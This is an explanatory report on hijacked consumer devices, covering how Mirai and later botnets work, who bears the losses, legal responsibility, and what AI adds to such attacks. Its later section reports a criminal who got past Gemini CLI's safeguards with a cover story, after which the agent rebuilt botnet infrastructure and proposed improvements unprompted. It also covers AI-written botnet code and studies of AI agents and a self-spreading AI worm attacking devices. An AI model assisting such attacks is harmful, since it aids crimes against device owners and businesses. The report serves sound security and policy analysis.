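# AI-Assisted Attacks on Poorly Secured Consumer Devices and Who Is Responsible for Them

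## How are cameras and routers taken over, and who is involved?

A connected device is a consumer product that joins a network, such as a camera, router, video recorder or TV box. The average home now has 24, according to the security company Bitdefender (2026). Each contains a small computer that stays on day and night, and criminals have been hijacking these computers in large numbers since at least 2016. Attackers commonly get in with the default password, which is set at the factory and is often the same on every unit of a model. They now also use AI models to write the software and run the attacks. The worst losses often fall on people who don't own the devices, such as a business whose website goes down because thousands of cameras in other people's homes are sending it junk traffic. Several parties could have made that less likely, and different rules apply to each.

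### How the attack works

An attacker can log in only to a device that is reachable from the internet, and most devices in a home are not. The router normally blocks connections that nobody inside has started, which is why a security researcher in Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* calls getting into a private network the hard part. But the router itself is connected directly to the internet, and some routers expose their login page to anyone online. *Mirai and Its Heirs*, a 2026 study by Censys, a company that scans the public internet, counted 117,000 such pages for one family of home fibre routers. A feature called Universal Plug and Play also lets devices such as cameras make the router let outside traffic through without the owner's knowledge.

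Finding these devices takes no skill once the software exists. A program contacts random internet addresses, notes which ones respond, and tries a short list of factory logins on them. These logins are easy to find because websites collect them for people who have lost the manual. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *No universal default passwords* explains that a shared password is much worse than a merely weak one because once a single attacker knows it, every unit of the model is open, and one piece of malware can attack them all. Mirai, the 2016 botnet whose leaked code many later ones copy, needed only about 60 username and password combinations. KrebsOnSecurity (2018), the site of the security journalist Brian Krebs, reported that Mirai could take over a cheap camera with factory settings about three minutes after it went online.

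After logging in, the attacker's software installs a small program on the device. The program contacts a server that the attacker controls and waits for commands. The device is now part of a botnet, a set of hijacked devices that one operator controls remotely. Often it also searches for other devices to take over, so the botnet grows without further human work.

Malware can be easy or nearly impossible to remove. The FBI's *AVrecon Malware-Infected Routers Exploited as Residential Proxies by SocksEscort* (2026) describes both cases for a single piece of malware. On some models a restart cleared it, although in at least one case the attackers' servers infected the device again. On others the attackers replaced the device's built-in software and disabled its update function, which made the infection practically permanent.

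Default passwords are only one way attackers take over devices. AVrecon got in mostly through known flaws in router software, and Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers seize on vulnerable IoT devices to spy, pivot and route traffic* that known flaws with available patches are by far the biggest risk to connected devices. Some products arrive with malware already on them. Researchers at Delft University of Technology examined six bestselling devices and found no factory password shared across units (van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues, 2026, *Am I Just Dumb?*). The closest was a printer's PIN, which differed on each unit and came on a label inside the machine. The sample is small and probably makes the market look safer than it is, since it leaves out unbranded and older products. Still, shared passwords seem to be a problem of particular brands and of devices already in people's homes,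 more than of all products on sale.

### Why the passwords exist and why owners rarely notice

A default login makes a device easier to set up and troubleshoot, according to University of California, Berkeley, researchers in a study covered by KrebsOnSecurity. Using the same login on every unit is cheapest because the factory can copy one software image onto every camera and print one manual. For unique passwords, the manufacturer has to generate each one, write it to the right unit and print a matching label. Such features add to production costs and can delay a launch, according to Electronic Specifier's *Most common passwords*. The cost can hardly be prohibitive if an ordinary home printer has a unique PIN, but even a small saving matters on a very cheap camera.

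When a camera becomes part of a botnet, its maker does not pay for the attack that follows. The Berkeley researchers argued that because buyers cannot see how secure a product is, they choose on price, which lowers quality across the market. *Large-Scale (Semi-)Automated Security Assessment of Consumer IoT Devices* (2025) states that makers have "hardly any incentive" to invest in more secure products.

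Some weaknesses come from software that the device maker didn't write. Device makers build on the software supplied with the chips they buy, and often no company takes responsibility for that underlying software. Censys found more than 500,000 internet-connected machines still running a web server program whose development ended in 2005. Some of them probably got it through a chip supplier's software without the device maker knowing.

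Owners seldom notice a hijacking. According to *Classification of cyber attacks on IoT and ubiquitous computing devices* (2023), the malicious activity runs in the background while the device appears normal. When the Berkeley researchers infected devices in a closed test, the extra power use was almost negligible. Routers and cameras also usually have no antivirus software. The only symptom may be a slow connection, which people can attribute to other causes.

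Telling owners to be more careful helps less than one would hope. Van Harten and colleagues gave 28 people the standard government advice to change the default password and watched each of them try it on three devices. In 33 of the 84 sessions, participants found no password setting at all. In 50, they reached the password for an online account with the vendor, which is separate from the login on the device, and in 49 of those they believed they had finished the task. They reached a password on the device itself in only one session. Most of these products may have had no default password to change, but no participant concluded that.

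Warning people directly may help them clean up infected devices. *Am I Infected?* (2025) covers a little more than two years of a Japanese web service that scans people's home devices. The service told 171 of its 114,747 users that a device had malware on it. Sixty-seven of them came back for another check, and 59 of those showed improvement. The infection rate was only 0.15%, but people who seek out a security check are perhaps not typical, and even a rate that low across many millions of homes is enough for a large botnet.

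### What hijacked devices are used for

The best-known use of hijacked devices is the DDoS attack, in which many devices flood a service with traffic until it stops working. Operators usually let others use their botnets too. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*, published in March 2026, describes four botnets with more than three million infected devices in total, mostly video recorders, cameras and routers. The operators sold access to other criminals, and the botnets were used to launch hundreds of thousands of attacks. Some victims received extortion demands, and some reported losses and repair costs in the tens of thousands of dollars.

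Criminals also use hijacked home devices to hide where their traffic comes from, which is less noticeable and may be more profitable. A bank login from abroad looks suspicious, but the same login from a house in the account holder's own city does not. Residential proxy services sell these connections. Some have the device owner's consent, but others do not, and the FBI's *Evading Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) warns that the owner can then appear responsible for the crime. SocksEscort, the service that AVrecon supplied, is believed to have sold access to about 369,000 devices since 2020. The IRS's *Authorities dismantle global malicious proxy service that deployed malware* (2026) puts the resulting fraud against Americans at millions of dollars. The trade also extends beyond the criminal underground. In July 2026 the FBI seized hundreds of web domains of NetNut, a proxy service run by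 a publicly traded Israeli company. Two weeks earlier, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) had reported that several security firms connected NetNut to a botnet of at least two million devices.

Hacked cameras can also be used for spying. In late 2025 South Korean police arrested four people for allegedly hacking more than 120,000 cameras in homes and businesses, according to The Independent's *More than 120,000 home cameras in South Korea hacked*. Simple passwords were among the weaknesses. The suspects allegedly turned the footage into sexually exploitative material, which then appeared on an overseas website. States are interested in cameras too. Check Point Research, part of a security company, saw attempts to hack cameras in Israel and several Gulf countries rise sharply in the first hours of the 2026 conflict in the Middle East. It thinks hacked cameras probably helped to assess strike damage or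 correct targeting in the war of June 2025. Whoever controls a camera can usually delete its stored footage or use the camera to try to break into other devices in the house.

### The parties and their kinds of responsibility

The attacker is the obvious culprit, but an attack often involves several attackers. One builds the botnet, another rents it, and a third may sell the software. Other parties meant no harm but made choices that contributed to the attack.

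The device maker is the company that makes the product or sells it under its own brand, and it chose the default password. If the maker is on another continent, the importer and the retailer may be the only businesses in the chain that a local authority or court can easily reach. The owner bought the device, plugged it in and perhaps never opened the settings. The internet provider carries the traffic out of the home. Krebs argued that large internet providers, hosting companies and network operators can do the most against DDoS attacks, since they can act on traffic that a household never sees.

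The AI developer, the company or group that trains and releases an AI model, is a new addition to this list. What it can do about an attack depends on how the attacker uses the model. If the attacker pays for a subscription, the work passes through the developer's systems, and the developer can detect it, refuse it or close the account. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the developer can't see this work after release.

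Third-party victims are people harmed by hijacked devices that belong to others. The device owner usually suffers a smaller loss, and is the only party that can be both a victim and responsible for the harm.

"Responsible" can mean three things here. One is criminal guilt, which the state prosecutes and punishes. Computer-crime laws are generally aimed at people who break in deliberately, so the attacker is guilty and the owner whose camera took part is not. Prosecution has practical limits. Within four months of the March 2026 operation, Aisuru, one of the four botnets, had more than twice as many known control servers as before, according to a rough count by Censys from a public database. A conviction also does little for the victim if the attacker has no money.

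A regulatory duty is a legal requirement, such as a ban on shared default passwords, that a public authority enforces through orders and fines. The authority can act before anyone has lost money, and it doesn't have to prove that a particular camera took part in a particular attack. But fines ordinarily go to the state, so they don't compensate a business that an attack knocked offline.

Civil liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for their loss. The victim has to bring the claim and show that the law gives them a right against this defendant and that the defendant's conduct or product led to the loss. This liability is separate from regulatory penalties, so a device maker might break a product rule and pay a fine but owe the victim nothing. An attacker might owe compensation for the whole loss and never pay it.

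### The example case

The following case is invented. It keeps the facts the same while the law changes, so that readers can compare the parties' positions.

In spring 2027 an attacker with little technical skill pays for a subscription to an AI agent, an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. The agent helps the attacker build a botnet of 20,000 cameras, all of the same brand, newly sold in the EU and with the same default password. The attacker uses the botnet to knock an online shop offline for two days. Each camera owner also bears some costs, and one family pays to recover home videos that the attack wiped.

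| Who loses | What they lose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop | Two days of business | €1,000,000 |
| 20,000 camera owners | €15 each | €300,000 |
| One family | Recovery of wiped home videos | €2,000 |
| Total | | €1,302,000 |

The size of the botnet is realistic, since the 2016 attack that kept Krebs's site offline for nearly four days used about 24,000 devices. The owners' €15 is also roughly in line with that attack, which the Berkeley researchers estimated cost about $13.50 per device, mostly for extra internet traffic. Krebs suspected that this was on the high side, and many owners would never see it on a bill. The shop's loss of a million is well above the tens of thousands of dollars that some victims of the 2026 botnets reported, but two lost days could plausibly cost a large retailer that much.

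The three losses differ in kind as well as in size. The shop bears more than three quarters of the total, but its loss is what lawyers call pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury or property damage. The owners' €300,000 is a large sum, but no single owner has much reason to sue over it. The family's €2,000 is the smallest loss in the table, and the only one caused by the destruction of something the victims had kept.

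## What did Mirai do, and who paid for it?

Mirai began spreading in August 2016 and grew out of a protection racket in online gaming. Large servers for the game Minecraft could earn a lot of money, and some players flooded them with junk traffic to slow their opponents down. Two young men from New Jersey and Pennsylvania, Paras Jha and Josiah White, ran a company that sold these servers protection against DDoS attacks. According to Censys, the company launched attacks that it then offered to stop, and also rented out attack time. Jha and White brought in a third man, Dalton Norman, to help build Mirai, the botnet behind the scheme.

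### How large it grew

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, a 2017 conference paper by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reconstructed the botnet's growth from seven months of data. Infected devices searched for new ones at random, so some of their requests reached the 4.7 million internet addresses that the researchers were monitoring. The researchers could identify these requests because Mirai replaced a normally random number in each one with the address it was contacting. They counted how many devices were searching at the start of each hour, since home connections change address often and a simple count of addresses would have been misleading. Over the seven months, 55.4 million addresses sent Mirai's requests, but the botnet was never close to that size.

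The first search for vulnerable devices came from a single machine at a U.S. hosting company on August 1 and lasted about two hours. The botnet appeared forty minutes later. Within a minute, 834 devices were searching for others to infect. Mirai had infected about 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. At first it doubled roughly every 75 minutes, much more slowly than Blaster, an older computer worm that doubled every nine minutes. One possible reason is that Mirai tried only ten logins on each device it found, picked at random from its list of 62. A device with one matching login therefore had only about a one in six chance of being infected at each attempt, but it was eventually infected because so many other devices kept trying.

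The botnet levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September, peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November and shrank to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. The peak is a poor measure of what factory passwords alone made possible, because it followed the appearance on November 26 of a version that also broke into home routers through a flaw in their remote-management software. Passwords alone probably account for a number closer to the September figure. KrebsOnSecurity put the botnet at more than 600,000 devices before the September attack on that site, at least twice the hourly count for that month. The larger number may include every device infected up to then, even those that a restart had since cleared of Mirai.

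Most of the infected devices were far from the people they harmed. On the day of the largest attack on Krebs, about 41% of the devices were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, whereas half of Mirai's later targets were in the United States. Most of the devices that Antonakakis and colleagues could identify were cameras, video recorders and routers, and Dahua, Huawei and ZTE were among the most common brands. The ranking of brands is uncertain because the researchers could identify the type or maker in only about a third of their records.

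### The attacks of 2016

The attack on Krebs's site reached 623 gigabits per second on September 21, 35 times the average of the 269 attacks on the site since 2012. Akamai, a company that shields websites from such traffic, had been protecting the site for free but stopped because the flood was starting to hurt its paying customers. Google then took over, also for free. Antonakakis and colleagues found that 96.4% of a sample of the attacking addresses matched addresses they had seen searching for new devices. The hosting company OVH was attacked the same week. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* puts the traffic in that attack at nearly one terabit (1,000 gigabits) per second.

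On October 21 a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that ran part of the system that translates website names into numeric addresses. The overload kept people from reaching Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Twitter and many other sites, although the sites themselves were working. These sites were probably not the attacker's target, since Antonakakis and colleagues found that the Dyn addresses under attack served Sony's PlayStation network and that the same botnet was hitting Xbox and other gaming services that day. About 71% of the attacking addresses matched Mirai's, so other hijacked machines may have taken part.

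Mirai's three creators probably did not carry out the attack on Dyn. Jha had posted the source code on a criminal forum on September 30, so anyone could set up a Mirai botnet. Antonakakis and colleagues later found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with each other, which suggests many separate operators. These operators added logins for more devices, and the researchers collected 371 different passwords across versions of Mirai.

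Having the code seems to have mattered more than improving it. The group that attacked Dyn showed no sign of having improved its software, yet it was the largest by one indirect measure, how often infected devices looked up its servers' addresses. Another group kept adding passwords and ranked only 19th by the same measure. In the five months after the code's release, the researchers counted 15,194 attacks on about 5,000 targets, including game servers, a Russian cooking blog and an Italian politician's website. The operators also used Mirai against each other, attacking 47 of the 484 control servers the researchers tracked.

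### What the attackers paid

Jha, White and Norman pleaded guilty in December 2017 to conspiracy under the U.S. computer-crime law. After Mirai, they had built another botnet of more than 100,000 devices, mostly in the United States, and used it to fake clicks on advertisements. In September 2018, a federal court in Alaska sentenced each of them to five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hackers' Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance*. They avoided prison largely because they had helped the FBI with other investigations.

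The court ordered $127,000 in restitution, and the three men gave up cryptocurrency that investigators had seized. It is unclear from the announcement whether each man owed $127,000 or the three owed it together. Either way, the restitution was small compared with the harm. The Berkeley researchers estimated that one attack cost device owners about $324,000, which doesn't include losses to Krebs, Akamai, OVH and everyone else who was attacked.

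A much larger order followed a month later in New Jersey, where Jha had admitted attacking Rutgers University. He had repeatedly shut down the login server that students and staff used to submit and collect coursework. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacker Who Launched Attacks On Rutgers University Ordered To Pay $8.6m* reports that the court ordered him to pay $8.6 million and confined him to his home for six months. Those attacks began in November 2014, before Mirai existed, so they can't all have come from Mirai's cameras and routers. The case suggests that a court will order a large payment when there is one identifiable victim with a documented loss. But Jha was 22, and the order doesn't mean that the university ever received the money.

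### The one victim that won in court

The clearest case of a victim recovering money comes from Liberia. A rival phone company, Cellcom, hired a British hacker, Daniel Kaye, to attack Lonestar, one of the country's main phone and internet providers. Prosecutors said at a hearing that Cellcom wanted to win over dissatisfied customers, according to Bloomberg's *Hacker Gets 32 Months for Attacks on Liberian Phone Company* (2019). Kaye adapted the leaked Mirai code. The Jersey Evening Post reports that he was paid $30,000, based on the prosecutor's account in court, while KrebsOnSecurity (2019) reports $10,000.

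Shadowserver's *Mirai Botnet #14* reports that Kaye's botnet also disrupted service for more than 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers in Germany in late November 2016, and that he received a 20-month suspended sentence there for the attack. A London court then sentenced him to 32 months in prison for the Liberian attacks.

Lonestar also sued for compensation in England. In 2023 the court held all five defendants liable: Kaye; Cellcom's chief executive; another Cellcom employee; Cellcom's former parent company; and Cellcom's Liberian business, by then renamed Orange Liberia. The companies were liable for what the executive and the employee had done. This was the first civil judgment over a cyberattack in England and Wales, according to Brick Court Chambers (2023), the barristers' chambers that represented Lonestar. The court applied Liberian law, so the case is weak authority for what a victim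 could claim elsewhere.

Lonestar claimed about $50 million but won only $3.6 million for lost profits and $0.7 million for expenses, according to One Essex Court (2023), whose barristers acted for Orange Liberia. Simmons & Simmons' *Lonestar wins just under $4.5m for Orange cyber attacks* (2023) explains that the court attributed most of the loss to Lonestar's weakening market position, and that Lonestar had not kept the technical records that would have shown what many of the attacks did. Lonestar had also turned down an early settlement offer that proved better than the judgment, so under English rules it had to pay Orange Liberia's legal costs from the date of that offer. This must have reduced how much of the award it kept.

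Lonestar's case is hard to copy. It could sue a solvent company because a competitor had ordered the attacks, but most victims of DDoS attacks will never find such a defendant. The online shop in the example case has none. If it sues anyone, it will also need server logs and sales records good enough to distinguish the effects of the attack from an ordinary bad week.

### What the device makers paid

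Lonestar did not name any device maker as a defendant, although Kaye's botnet depended on badly secured devices. No device maker appears to have compensated the target of a Mirai attack in the other cases either. A private settlement could have gone unreported, but there is no sign of one.

Among makers, Hangzhou Xiongmai Technology, a Chinese company whose parts were in many cheap cameras and video recorders, came closest to paying for its choices. Days after the attack on Dyn, it said it would recall some earlier products sold in the United States, strengthen its password functions and send out a patch for products made before April 2015. It also said the biggest problem was users who didn't change their passwords, and it denied that its products made up most of the attacking devices, Fortune (2016) reported. At the same time, it threatened to sue Krebs and others for damaging its reputation,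 according to KrebsOnSecurity (2016).

Blaming users was a convenient but weak defence. Mirai logged in through Telnet, an old text-based service for controlling a machine remotely, which most camera owners never see. Changing the password in the camera's menu or app would not necessarily have changed the Telnet password. Van Harten and colleagues' participants had trouble finding any device password, which also weakens the case for blaming users.

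The recall was also small. Xiongmai told Reuters that it covered up to 10,000 webcams (Fortune, 2016), while Antonakakis and colleagues worked with a list of about 107,000 addresses from the Dyn attack alone. A U.S. recall also couldn't reach the half of Mirai's devices that were in South America and Southeast Asia. Recalls work badly for this kind of defect because the owner has to send back a camera that seems to work fine and may carry another company's name. KrebsOnSecurity (2018) later compared Xiongmai's products to toxic sludge and wrote that the company still refused to clean up its act.

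Even a complete recall would not have compensated Dyn or Krebs. In *Security Economics of the Internet of Things* (Schneier on Security, 2016), the security technologist Bruce Schneier suggested making manufacturers liable so that people like Krebs could sue them. The laws that followed in several countries mostly set security requirements instead.

### What the owners paid

The estimate of $13.50 per device comes from rIoT, a project by four researchers at Berkeley: Kim Fong, Kurt Hepler, Rohit Raghavan and Peter Rowland. They bought several devices and tried to infect them with Mirai in a closed network. Only two could still run it, a Samsung camera and a Dreambox video recorder, and on the camera they first had to use a different flaw to switch Telnet on. They measured how much electricity and internet traffic the devices used before and after infection.

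The differences were small. The infected recorder used less than 1% more power, although the camera used at least 13% more when connected by cable. In half an hour, the infected recorder sent or received about 3 megabytes and the camera more than 6, or just under 1 on wifi, according to The Register's *Mirai botnet cost you $13.50 per infected thing, say boffins* (2018). The researchers used these measurements to build a cost model, which put the total for 24,000 devices in the attack on Krebs at $323,973.75.

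The method isn't precise enough to estimate each owner's cost to the cent. It extrapolates from two devices to a whole botnet, and its results for the same camera differed sixfold depending on how the camera was connected. The number of devices is also doubtful. It comes from an interview with one of Mirai's convicted creators. If only 24,000 devices had produced the peak of roughly 620 gigabits per second, each would have had to send about 26 megabits per second. That is a lot for cheap cameras on home connections, and Antonakakis and colleagues found signs that Mirai's devices had little computing power or bandwidth. In their data, a one-minute attack four days later, after the site had moved to Google, came from almost 159,000 addresses. If many more than 24,000 devices took part in the earlier attack, the same traffic would have cost each owner less.

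The owner of a hijacked device might have paid extra or had a slower connection if their plan had a monthly data limit. Otherwise, the internet provider bore the cost of carrying the traffic. The Berkeley researchers told KrebsOnSecurity that providers would probably pass these costs on as higher fees, in which case households without a hijacked camera paid too.

Still, the estimate shows how much more the attack cost others than it cost the attacker, who had rented the devices for a few hundred dollars. Akamai thought that continuing to protect the site would have cost millions. According to Krebs, U.S. prosecutors often want to see $50,000 to $100,000 of damage before they take a case, and many victims never come forward. He suggested that estimates like Berkeley's could help more cases reach that threshold by counting the device owners' losses.

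### Mirai's successors and the 2026 takedown

Botnets descended from Mirai are now far more powerful than the original. Aisuru, which researchers first identified in 2024, attacks routers, video recorders and other devices through newly found flaws in their software. In 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues called random default passwords a first step and predicted that attackers would move on to software flaws. A ban on shared passwords would protect the cameras in the example case, but it wouldn't stop Aisuru.

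Kimwolf, an offshoot of Aisuru that appeared in October 2025, also gets around the protection that a router normally gives. It targets Android devices with an open debugging service, which lets a developer control the device from another machine. Most of these devices aren't meant to be reachable from the internet, so Kimwolf reaches them through residential proxy networks. Once a device in the home relays outside traffic, an attacker can use it to contact other devices on the same home network.

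The U.S. Justice Department says that some attacks by these botnets reached about 30 terabits per second, nearly 50 times the peak of the attack on Krebs. Aviatrix, a security vendor, attributes a record attack of 31.4 terabits per second to Aisuru. According to U.S. court documents, Aisuru issued more than 200,000 attack commands. JackSkid, a smaller botnet, issued more than 90,000, Kimwolf more than 25,000 and Mossad more than 1,000. Some of the attacks hit the U.S. Defense Department's network.

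On March 19, 2026, U.S. investigators seized internet domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure belonging to the four botnets, which by then had infected more than three million devices. Canadian and German police acted against the operators on the same day. In May the FBI announced the arrest of a Canadian man on charges of running Kimwolf.

The operation hurt the botnets, though apparently not for long. Censys found that only 9% of Aisuru's reported control servers were still active afterwards, but by July the number of known servers was more than twice its old level. Volunteers submit the reports behind both figures, so part of the increase could reflect more people looking for them.

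Censys's own scans show a similar pattern among Kimwolf's targets. The number of devices whose debugging service was exposed to the internet fell by more than 500 right after the takedown and has since returned to nearly the level of a year earlier. This is weak evidence about the botnet itself, because outside scans can't detect the devices Kimwolf reaches inside home networks, and the drop is tiny for a botnet of this size.

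Nokia's Deepfield team, which took part in the operation, reports that Kimwolf broke up into more than 20 competing botnets and that the number of devices taking part in DDoS attacks on a given day rose from about one million to between eight and nine million, a figure Censys also cites. But record-breaking attacks became less common, which would fit a shift to more operators who each control fewer devices, much like what happened after Jha published Mirai's code.

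The March operation mostly removed servers, leaving the hijacked devices in people's homes with the same weaknesses. In Mirai's decline in early 2017, by contrast, Antonakakis and colleagues saw signs that some internet providers had stepped in. Between September 2016 and the end of February 2017, the number of infected devices fell by 98.5% on the network of Telefónica Colombia, by 90% on that of the Vietnamese provider VNPT and by 80% on that of Claro, a Latin American provider. Deutsche Telekom could fix its customers' routers quickly through an automatic update mechanism, so the customers had to do very little themselves.

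## What does AI add to these attacks?

Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of devices in 2016 using a short list of factory logins and no AI. An attacker who uses AI today might have managed the same attack with older tools, so we can't tell from traces of AI in a botnet how much difference the AI made. A better measure is counterfactual contribution, which is how much less likely or smaller the harm would have been without one party's involvement.

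### How to measure a contribution

AI's contribution to an attack is the expected loss with AI minus the expected loss without it. This is p₁L₁ − p₀L₀, where p₁ and L₁ are the probability and size of the loss with AI, and p₀ and L₀ are the same without it. AI can contribute by making an attack more likely or more damaging. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of knocking a shop offline with AI and a 40% chance without it, and the shop would lose €1 million in either case. The expected loss is €500,000 with AI and €400,000 without it, so AI contributes €100,000.

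The same calculation works for the other parties. If unique passwords would have cut the attacker's chance of success from 50% to 5%, the shared password contributes €450,000 to the expected loss. The two contributions add up to €550,000, which is more than the expected loss, because they overlap. They therefore can't be used directly as each party's share of the bill.

How much AI adds also depends on what the attacker would have done instead. Someone who loses access to one AI model might switch to another, rent an existing botnet or give up. If another model would have worked equally well, one developer's model can add almost nothing even when AI as a whole adds a lot. Renting a botnet is also a realistic alternative, as the attack on Krebs's site showed.

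The most direct evidence of what AI adds would come from giving similar people the same task with and without AI. Real incidents can't provide this comparison, because investigators see only the attack that happened and have to guess how it would have gone without AI.

### AI in real botnets

The most detailed evidence comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In 2026 it analysed the complete source code of TuxBot v3, software for hijacking connected devices and renting them out for DDoS attacks. The developer had an AI model write much of the code and did very little to clean it up. It still contains the model's working notes, including "I created them so I should know?", and about 60 files begin with a warning that the code is only for education and authorized security research.

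About 70% of the software worked, including the functions that find devices, guess their logins, keep control of them and flood a target. TuxBot has a list of 1,496 username and password combinations, compared with Mirai's 62. A note in the file shows that the developer imported the list from an existing collection rather than generating it with AI. TuxBot also includes features taken from Aisuru and other botnets.

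The parts meant to let TuxBot take over devices without a factory login mostly failed. The developer had gathered exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws, for more than 30 families of devices and built three systems to use them. The program never starts the first system, the second rejects its own files, and the third garbles the exploits before sending them. One route that needs no password does work, because TuxBot can find Android devices with an open debugging service, the weakness that Kimwolf uses. The software lists 78 attacks, but they lead to only five kinds of flood and an unfinished function for mining cryptocurrency.

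Unit 42 traces most of the bugs to the AI-written code, which looks convincing but which the developer apparently never checked. The bugs offer limited reassurance, because the researchers repaired some of the broken features with a few prompts to an AI model. The operator's live server also differs slightly from the code, which suggests that a newer version exists.

AI probably saved the developer a lot of work. Unit 42 thinks it allowed the developer, who may have worked alone, to build TuxBot, a botnet that runs on 17 types of processor and has encrypted control channels and a rental panel. But the project may not have been quick, since the developer copied an existing attack tool in January 2025 and the first TuxBot sample surfaced a year later. TuxBot also shares servers with Keksec, a group known for running several botnets at once, so the developer probably wasn't a beginner. Unit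 42 doesn't say how many devices were infected, so it's impossible to tell whether TuxBot harmed anyone the group's other botnets wouldn't have.

Another criminal used AI to run a botnet day to day. TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, obtained 200 session logs from a Russian-speaking attacker known as "bandcampro". He worked with Google's AI agent Gemini CLI from March 19 to April 21, 2026, after using a cover story to get around its safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026), the botnet consisted of eight computers in a dental clinic, and Gemini rebuilt the control infrastructure in six minutes. TrendAI also counted 59 improvements that Gemini proposed unprompted. The entire control operation fit into three text files totaling about 5 kilobytes.

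The botnet had only eight office computers, and an experienced operator could have kept a script ready to rebuild the server. AI seems to have done work that would otherwise have taken experience or a helper. Rebuilding quickly could matter more for a large botnet, since TrendAI warns that takedowns lose their effect when attackers can rebuild faster than defenders can respond. However, there is no evidence that AI helped Aisuru recover after the March 2026 takedown.

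AI had an even smaller role in the botnet that Joe Security, a maker of malware analysis software, describes in *ToxNetV2*. The company found that the operator's control program sends information about the botnet to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model suggests actions, and the operator has to approve any that have serious effects, while some minor housekeeping happens automatically. The infected devices scan, spread and attack without using the model, so the botnet could go on spreading if the model became unavailable. Although anyone can download GLM-5.2, the operator used it through an online service run by Nvidia, so Nvidia could have cut off access.

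The strongest claim that AI helps unskilled attackers comes from Amazon. Its cloud division reported that a Russian-speaking person or small group with limited technical ability had used ordinary AI tools to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, which businesses use to filter their internet traffic, in over 55 countries. Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, says in CRN's *AI Let 'Unsophisticated' Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* that working this way "would have previously required substantial resources and technical expertise".

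Schmidt's claim is about what the attackers could have done without AI, which Amazon couldn't observe. It fits the attacker in the example case well, but it is an expert's judgement about one campaign. Unskilled attackers could already operate at scale before AI by using Mirai's leaked code. The six hundred devices in this campaign are few by comparison, although a firewall is worth more to an attacker than a camera because it protects a whole company's network.

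### Laboratory tests on connected devices

Laboratory tests can show more clearly what AI can do. In *VEXAIoT*, Swinea, Aryal and colleagues (2026) gave two cooperating AI agents, both based on ChatGPT 5.1, a series of attacks to carry out on virtual machines. One agent examined the target and planned the attacks, and the other executed them. The main target was IoTGoat, a router system deliberately built with common weaknesses for people to practise on.

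The researchers ran ten kinds of attack on IoTGoat 20 times each, and three more kinds on a second deliberately vulnerable system. The agents succeeded in 247 of 260 runs (95%), and most attacks took less than a minute. In seven of the 13 failures, less than 3% of all runs, the model refused to help.

In one attack, the agents recovered a factory password stored in the router's software in 18 of 20 attempts. Successful attempts took 139 seconds on average, but the model accounted for only 28 of those seconds. The AI chose and started an ordinary password-cracking program that attackers already had, and this program took up most of the remaining time.

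The test was much easier than a real attack. The attacker was already on the target's network, and public attack scripts existed for some of the flaws. In one sample output, the model names the IoTGoat exercise and the flaw it involves, so it may have worked partly from memory. The 95% shows that the agents can do this work, but not whether they do it better than people or a conventional program, because Swinea and colleagues did not test either on the same tasks.

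*ALIoTh* (Pironti, Arena and colleagues, 2026) describes a second project, closer to the example case, in which one AI agent plans an attack, others carry it out, and another looks up known weaknesses. The planned tests use a camera with a default password, a smart plug and a gateway that passes messages between devices. The attacker is assumed to be on the same network and to have a list of the devices with their models and software versions, which someone attacking a home network would first have to find out. The paper lists what will be measured, such as the time to full control and the success rate, but reports no results because the experiments were still under way when it came out.

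### AI that spreads by itself

A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to the next without human help. Mirai spread this way, but it could only try the logins its creators had given it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues at the University of Toronto and other institutions, examines whether a worm could use an AI model to work out a different attack for each machine.

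They ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and connected devices. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-center graphics chip. On average, it identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. The paper also gives 73.8% as the share of the network taken over, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The higher figure seems to come from dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 weaknesses.

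Most individual attacks failed. These are the totals for all 15 runs:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack started | 954 | |
| Correct weakness identified | 785 | 82% |
| Full control of the machine | 346 | 44% |
| Working copy installed | 306 | 88% |

Fewer than a third of the attempts produced a new copy. When an attempt failed, the model had usually found the right weakness but written faulty attack code. The worm still spread because its copies kept trying, as Mirai's had.

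This is the best evidence that AI can adapt to different devices. The machines had many different weaknesses, so a worm with one fixed exploit would soon have run out of targets. Three of the machines had flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts when it was given published information about these flaws. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that existing tools can run many ready-made exploits automatically, but argue that turning them into a reliable worm takes a lot of engineering.

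Attacks that depended on credentials were among the worm's least successful. Fewer than half succeeded, often because the worm first had to find the right password on another machine. The worm was also far slower than Mirai, needing about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network, because asking a model what to do next hundreds of times per target takes far longer than trying ten passwords.

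The network was also easier to attack than a real one. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, none had antivirus software or other active defences, and each could reach all the others. The worm started inside the network. During the main runs, the model ran on a shared pool of chips, so the worm didn't need to get it running on captured machines. When the researchers tested that step separately, it worked in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Connected devices were too weak to run the model, so they had to send requests to a machine with a graphics chip.

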